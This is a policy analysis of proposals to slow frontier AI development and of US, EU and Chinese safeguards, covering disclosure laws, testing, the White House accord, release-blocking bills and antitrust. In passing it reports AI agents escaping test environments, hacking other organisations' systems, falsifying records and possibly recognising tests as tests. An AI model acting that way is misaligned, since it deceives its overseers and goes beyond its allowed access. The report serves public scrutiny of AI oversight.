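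When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He writes that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and attack, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (getting models to behave as intended).

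His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
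3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, on anything from banning a few plainly dangerous uses to a general slowdown.

Rivals backed him within days, but they supported different things. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to follow suit. Altman stressed that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and he did not want to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Musk had suggested during the summer that competitors get a week or two to test one another's new models, since they have the expertise and an incentive to find faults. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind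 called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He had his own proposal for a standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would design tests for national security risks. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to letting a handful of companies control it.

These endorsements didn't specify how much slower development should be, and gaining much time would require a large slowdown. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away at the present pace. If developers slowed down by a quarter, it would arrive in 16 months. They would have to halve their pace to gain one year and cut it to a third to gain two.

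Anthropic's first voluntary measures fall far short of that. In November the company promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to consider would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so they are more useful for judging the rough size of the effect than for predicting dates.

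In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had earlier mocked Amodei for proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, and after the promise of 14 days he corrected that figure to 85.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop", but that sentence does not specify a test result or an incident that would justify a halt. His argument also implies that a year of extra safety research on current models would be evidence against pacing if it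 produced nothing that worked on the next ones. His 2023 question about what to do with the time would then apply again.

### Stop by international agreement

Lifland agrees with much of Amodei's plan but thinks it rests on a mistaken estimate. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland and his colleagues believe this would take many years of slower development, because they doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so it cannot get that much time by acting alone.

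He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy some time and show China that the United States is serious. He thinks it should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he links to two detailed plans for doing so. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down by other means.

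This proposal is more defensible than the open-ended unilateral halt because it includes a way out, but it still uses up lead time before anyone knows whether China will agree. If the lead is nine months and talks fail after six, American developers would have three months left for careful work instead of nine. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that even a coordinated slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, and a full stop would be harder still.

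Lifland could reply that nine months of careful work achieves little if the job takes many years. On his estimate, the United States would be trading a small chance of safety for a larger one. The whole argument depends on that estimate. If researchers found a way to show with high confidence that a far more capable model was safe, Lifland would no longer need the pause, because he wants to block dangerous systems only until people know how to build them safely. If there were clear signs that China would race whatever the United States did, he would switch to his fallback plan.

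### Do not slow down, because rivals will not

President Trump answered Amodei the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang (2026) in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that on 14 September Trump called the idea of a robot takeover "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

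The strongest form of the argument against a slowdown is that someone will build the most powerful AI anyway, so slowing down only changes who does. If a careful country slows down and a careless one doesn't, the danger is the same but worse people are in charge of the technology. Amodei accepts much of this argument, which is why he rejects a pause.

Some executives argue, for reasons unrelated to China, that companies can be relied on to manage safety themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each laboratory already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, because it faces significant liability for harm. Huang said market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened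 them.

Sacks is right that they could, but Karnofsky's objection to a unilateral pause also applies here, since competitors would carry on. Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms, because they cannot pay for damage greater than everything they own.

The argument about China also has gaps. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much, and for how long. A small advantage on a frontier model would not obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Coxon similarly warned that running the race with China "could be equally dangerous".

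A defender can reply that being behind is worse even if nobody can measure the lead exactly. This is persuasive for cyberattacks or weapons that a government would direct, but much less so for loss of control, because an American system that escapes its developer harms Americans whether or not China has a better one.

The administration has also been less opposed to precaution than the president's remarks suggest. In June it suspended access to Anthropic's models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 30 September that Trump and six companies had signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Meta was among the signatories, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. So the administration's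 position is that companies should accept checks that do not cause the country to lose its lead.

Its members have not said what would make them accept a slowdown. By their own reasoning, proof that China was also slowing down should be enough, since it would remove their main objection. An attack by AI agents that did serious damage in the United States would also make it difficult for them to keep calling such dangers imaginary.

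### Who gains from a slowdown, and who should decide

Opponents of the September plan quickly questioned the motives behind it. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of rules to protect an early lead from newer rivals. He added that Anthropic faced enormous liability if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strictly enforced. His objection is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, since a rule that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect their lead.

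Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, because Anthropic was leading the race and kept preparing to sell its shares to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, put off its own share sale while it continued its safety work. In his reading, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and the company can revise any part that gets in its way.

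Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic or its investors pay them as much as Anthropic's own staff, they depend on the company they examine. If they earn a fifth as much as the staff they sit beside, they will eventually apply for those jobs. He expects the arrangement to resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to check its client Enron, more than modern bank supervision.

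Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects for a different reason. He says that under Amodei's plan, a few powerful laboratories in one country, exempted from antitrust law, would agree on how fast the technology should advance. Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those laboratories. Huang also has one, because his company sells the chips that faster development requires.

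None of this affects whether agents can break out of a test environment. Outside investigators read the July transcripts, so neither they nor their readers have to trust Amodei's motives. Motives matter more when the evidence is private, as with the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The public then has to trust Anthropic for part of the case for a slowdown, and Anthropic may profit from one.

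Karpf's argument is therefore about who should set the pace. It is a strong argument for governments to write the rules themselves, choose the evaluators and decide how to pay them. It does not justify inaction, nor does Karpf suggest that governments should do nothing. He calls the existing race between a few unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

### What the disagreement turns on

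Each position is sensible if certain things are true, and most of those things are open to evidence.

| Position | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Regulate on demonstrated evidence | Harms start small, and governments act quickly once they see them |
| Restrict when a trigger fires | Tests reveal the danger early enough to build safeguards |
| Resilience and reform first | Defences can spread as fast as dangerous capabilities |
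| Slow down now | A year or two of extra safety research greatly reduces the risk |
| Stop by agreement | Safety needs many years, and rivals will accept and keep a deal |
| Do not slow down | A lead brings lasting advantages, and developers keep control of what they build |

People disagree most openly about how fast AI is progressing. Amodei says AI is already building its successors, while Kapoor and colleagues say agents cannot write an acceptable research paper. Both observations are accurate, but they describe different things. How fast whole laboratories progress, which METR has begun to estimate, matters more for deciding when to take precautions than whether a single agent can work alone.

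Warning time depends on the kind of danger as well as on speed. Someone who expects harms to grow gradually, with many small incidents before a large one, can wait for demonstrated evidence before regulating. The 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by October give that expectation some support, because they were small and came first. But a warning helps only if someone recognises it, and OpenAI's staff did not understand the agents' messages they saw before the attack on Hugging Face. Triggers have a similar problem, because they depend on tests that the newest models may recognise as tests.

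There is very little evidence on whether people would use a delay well. Amodei's claim that current models are a "gold mine" for safety research is plausible, and the company he runs could show what it has found. A slowdown also costs money and gains almost no time if it leaves the fastest part of AI development untouched. Lifland estimates that postponing a major training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He expects more from limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

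Reciprocity is the hardest of these questions to settle by argument, because nobody can find out whether a rival will slow down without making it an offer. China's first public response was discouraging. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". But when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline doesn't limit either country's AI development, so it shows only that both governments will talk about accidents. Amodei argues that a modest speed limit would require little more than that, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, a government could offer such a limit and see how its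 rival responds before risking its lead on anything larger.

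## Domestic safeguards, from disclosure to stopping a release

A government can make an AI developer publish its safety plans, test its models, or hold a model back. By early December 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring disclosure, the mildest of these measures. The European Union had a stricter law in force, while the US federal government relied mainly on voluntary agreements. Several proposals in Congress would let a regulator block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

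| Measure | What sets it off | Who decides | What the developer must do | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations in training; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Developer writes the rules, attorney general enforces them | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No routine check on compliance |
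| New York's RAISE Act | Similar limits, from January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | European Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly covers models on the EU market |
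| US testing agreements | The developer's consent | Developer | Give government testers access | None | Developer can decline |
| White House accord | The company's signature | Company and the auditor it hires | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | None | Companies define their own controls |

### Disclosure and incident reports

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Lawfare described it as the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

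Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The California law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The July attack on Hugging Face was the most informative AI incident of SB 53's first year, but the law did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is physically injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack was nowhere near that scale. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour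 and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, so a lawyer might have argued that the attack fell into this last category, but the case would have been weak.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

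A wider definition would not be enough, because the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. Three of the four cases OpenAI added to its public list in October had gone unnoticed until August or September. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The law would work better if it also required monitoring.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related complaint that companies must keep their own promises, but nobody systematically checks whether they do. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

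The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million, the maximum fine, in about ten and a half minutes. If following its framework meant a delay that cost $500 million, breaking it would be cheaper unless the developer expected at least 500 maximum fines. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which may deter it more than the fine.

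*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, assesses SB 53 more favourably. Some of its many writers had worked on the California report that inspired the law. It presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government uses that evidence to write better rules later. But it also recommends that California build up independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These recommendations point to large gaps in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence.

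New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version legislators first passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and relies on disclosure instead. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

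The federal government might still override these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and requested a proposal for a single national standard. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national policy framework, but Congress has not enacted it.

### Risk assessment under EU law

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also add models below the EU threshold, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong.

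A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the EU's limit but less than a third of California's.

A developer whose model is above the EU limit must test it, including by attacking it. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must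 still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

Signatories to the code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was physically hurt. This reporting rule matches the incidents that have happened much more closely than SB 53 does.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the separate rules for high-risk applications.

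The European Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve models before they enter the EU market. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Act applies less clearly to models used inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The July attack involved both an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, so the Act might cover only part of a single incident.

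### Testing by agreement

The US government tests frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to such testing in 2024, when the centre had another name, and further agreements followed in May 2026. Companies have reason to take part because government experts know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company's own testers do not. But a developer can refuse testing, or release the model regardless of the results.

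In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed a new executive order from Trump as an incremental step towards a greater role for government. In August the White House followed with a voluntary testing framework that it did not publish. In *Cato's Londoño*, a press release from the libertarian Cato Institute, policy analyst Juan Londoño complained that the White House had overlooked a basic question: "What does this regulation aim to achieve?" A test meant to warn defenders about new hacking techniques can be useful even if the model goes on sale the next day, but a test meant to keep dangerous models off the market needs a standard and someone who can enforce it. If the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which kind of test it provides for, and the public has little reason to feel safer.

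Making the tests compulsory could leave CAISI with more models than it can test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a proposed testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Suppose five developers each release a new model every two months, and a team of testers needs six weeks per model. CAISI would have 30 models to test each year, and one team could test between eight and nine, so it would need four teams. With only two, it would fall behind by about 13 models a year.

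The wording of the law determines what happens to those 13. A shortage of testers delays safe and dangerous models alike if developers must wait for CAISI to test a model before releasing it, but lets untested models through if developers may release once a deadline passes. The institute also points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Private firms could add staff more quickly if the number of developers grew, but somebody would have to supervise them.

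### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), asks each company for four layers of control:

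1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

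The clause about hacking was a response to actual incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. Because the accord covers training, it applies to behaviour that a rule about releases would not cover.

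The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with a government task force. Stan lists them in full. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

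The auditors will therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. They will assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how the controls are meant to operate. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI's monitoring program worked might have approved it in July, even though the company was not using it on the tests that went wrong. To be useful, the audit would have to cover where the company uses its controls and whether they are strong enough for the risk.

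Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu's summary of the terms was that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Cato's analyst was less critical of the accord than of the August framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. The difference makes sense from a libertarian point of view, because the accord is public and puts companies in charge of their own safety, whereas the framework was an unpublished government process with no clear aim. Companies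 can also revise their own controls much faster than Congress can amend a law.

The main objection is that the people who profit from a model also set the limits on it. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, argues that the pact lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made a broader case against self-regulation in September, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), where he wanted to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest.

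Wheeler is right about the accord as it stands, because its text sets no penalty for a company that misses every deadline. A company's promise may still carry some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive and might treat broken safety promises the same way. The accord also leaves room for firmer rules: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

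### Proposals to block a release

China already requires a check before many AI products reach the public. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules mainly cover what a chatbot may say, rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon. That may change, because in November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

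The United States has no such gate, but its leading developers have begun to ask for one. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards. They differed on how much power the government should have, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted it to have the most.

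His June proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AI models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

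Amodei wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws in the meantime. Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills had settled that question for cyberattacks. This is the if-then approach applied to legislation, although Anthropic never wrote down beforehand what evidence would be enough.

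Aviation is a less reassuring model than it sounds, because the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane only after many other countries had. Testers who depend on the company can miss a fatal flaw, and Amodei's option of private evaluators might carry the same risk. The grounding also shows why a regulator needs the power to reverse an approval. With AI, that power is effective only while the developer controls every copy of the model.

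Three proposals in Congress would allow the government to block an AI release. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Developers could not easily tell beforehand what would lead to a block |
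| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A slow regulator would hold back safe models too |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Approval and blocking differ in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would keep a model with a doubtful test result off the market until the regulator was satisfied, whereas a power to block would let the developer go ahead unless the regulator stepped in. Requiring approval suits models whose weights will be public, since a mistaken release can't be undone. For a model that its developer can switch off, a power to block does less damage when concerns about the model turn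 out to be unfounded.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but it might take effect too late. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect in July 2028. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet by September 2027. He may be wrong about the date, but a bill meant for dangers this close should at least let the regulator use its emergency powers as soon as it becomes law.

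The bills' prospects depend on the new Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto anything the Democrats passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI draft. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction.

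The government has already stopped one frontier model, Fable 5, within days of issuing an order in June, though Anthropic says the order gave no specific reasons. A new law could make such orders more common but also less arbitrary. Amodei's June plan would limit the power to block models to the four risk areas and include safeguards against political favouritism. These limits would also protect the public, since a president who could block models at will might use the threat to make a company help him.

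### Rules for what happens inside the company

A power to block releases does not stop a developer from using a dangerous model itself. Amodei's proposals changed on this point between June and November. His earlier plan dealt mainly with deployment, and the November essay extends the rules to training and internal use. Stanton sets out its five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
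2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block internal training and use as well as releases, through a well-defined process.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants these to be compulsory because a single careless company could endanger everyone. He also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm just because it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but argues that Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still "woefully inadequate".

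Embedded evaluators can see more than the accord's auditors. An auditor might visit once a year and examine the controls the company presents, while an embedded evaluator could read internal messages, attend meetings, and notice that a safeguard is missing. An outsider whose only job was to look for problems might have understood the agent messages that puzzled OpenAI's staff before the July attack, though nobody can be sure.

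Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end their access whenever it likes. It can also keep findings secret, as it did with much of the evidence in METR's October assessment. A law would have to specify who can dismiss an evaluator, what the evaluator may publish, and whom the evaluator should alert when something looks dangerous. The SAFE AI draft would use government evaluators, which partly answers Karpf's question about who pays them.

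The speed limit is the most unusual of the five principles. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model may not help improve future frontier models. This would limit how many times a year one generation of AI can help build the next. A 90-day wait would allow at most four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would hardly limit the pace, since it would allow up to 26.

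The advantage of this rule over a single pause is that it has little effect while progress is slow and a large one once progress becomes very fast. With a 60-day wait, a generation that took a year to build would take 14 months. If AI kept speeding up research until a new generation took one month to build, the same wait would stretch each cycle to three months.

But the rule limits the number of steps, not their size. Developers could save up improvements and release them in one large jump, which would be harder to test than several small ones. They could also split an advance into versions that are each only slightly better, so that none counts as "significantly" more capable. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait. Research with older models would continue during the wait, which is one reason to expect a smaller slowdown than calculated.

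The fifth principle needs a measure of progress that regulators can enforce, and nobody has one yet. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, for example, had an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so a regulator could not have used it to tell whether the company was breaking a hypothetical legal cap of 1.5 times. A limit on the computing power a company uses for research would be much easier to check, though it would limit progress only indirectly.

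Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, published its own proposal in December. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Unlike Amodei's proposal, it would tighten limits on self-improving AI as a system becomes more autonomous and more capable. People could still use AI in research that they direct themselves. This targets the danger more precisely than a fixed wait, but it depends on distinguishing real direction from a formality, such as a researcher approving 500 decisions by AI agents in an afternoon.

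The paper's most useful idea for a precautionary law is to give the government graduated powers in advance. Officials could start by demanding information or further tests, then impose safeguards or conditions on a release, and eventually restrict access to computing power. This would give them options between doing nothing and shutting a model down, as the Fable 5 order in effect did. Microsoft also wants high-risk systems to have a "safety brake" outside the developer's model that can pause or isolate them, and wants sellers of large amounts of computing power to identify their customers. Microsoft is one of the biggest of those sellers, so the identification rule would burden it too, though smaller rivals might find it harder to comply.

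### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if the leading companies all want a slower pace, agreeing on one is legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers normally gain when companies compete to improve their products, so an agreement to improve them more slowly looks much like an agreement to raise prices. Offenders can go to prison, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their damages.

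Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and held that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Pacts about the pace of technology also warrant distrust because they can slow safety technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

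Companies are free to slow down separately, even if each hopes the others will follow, and to ask Congress together for a law that binds them all. But it can be expensive for them to show in court that they shared an opinion rather than made an agreement. On 18 September, six days after the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar statements alone do not prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence of private coordination.

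Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His opinion also matters because he is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose ways to structure safety talks without an exemption.

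A company can consistently ask for both a legal limit and an antitrust waiver, since it might want to talk to its rivals until the limit is in place. The better objection is that companies may not need a waiver for most of what they want to discuss. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve certain voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that join them a defence against antitrust claims.

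The effect on competition depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared rule against running thousands of agents without monitoring them resembles an ordinary safety standard, and companies could still compete to build the best model. Agreeing not to train a larger model before June would limit that competition. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, argues that the first kind of rule is useful. The former FTC chair Lina Khan believes existing law can deal with dangerous AI products, but Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes after the harm. If it were enough, he argues, there would be little need for organisations that set safety standards in advance for building materials and electrical goods.

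In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for safety standards, but a joint limit on the pace of development would need more, because a regulator's reassurance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

A limit set by Congress avoids the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. Elected officials would choose the pace, whereas a waiver would leave that choice to the companies.

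## When risk calls for international coordination

A limit set by Congress would bind every AI company in the United States but not those in China. This matters little for some dangers. For example, requiring American developers to isolate their test agents properly removes most of the danger from those agents, whatever developers elsewhere do. Domestic rules are not enough when the harm crosses borders, when development can move abroad, or when fear of a rival keeps a government from restraining its own developers.

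### Where domestic rules run out

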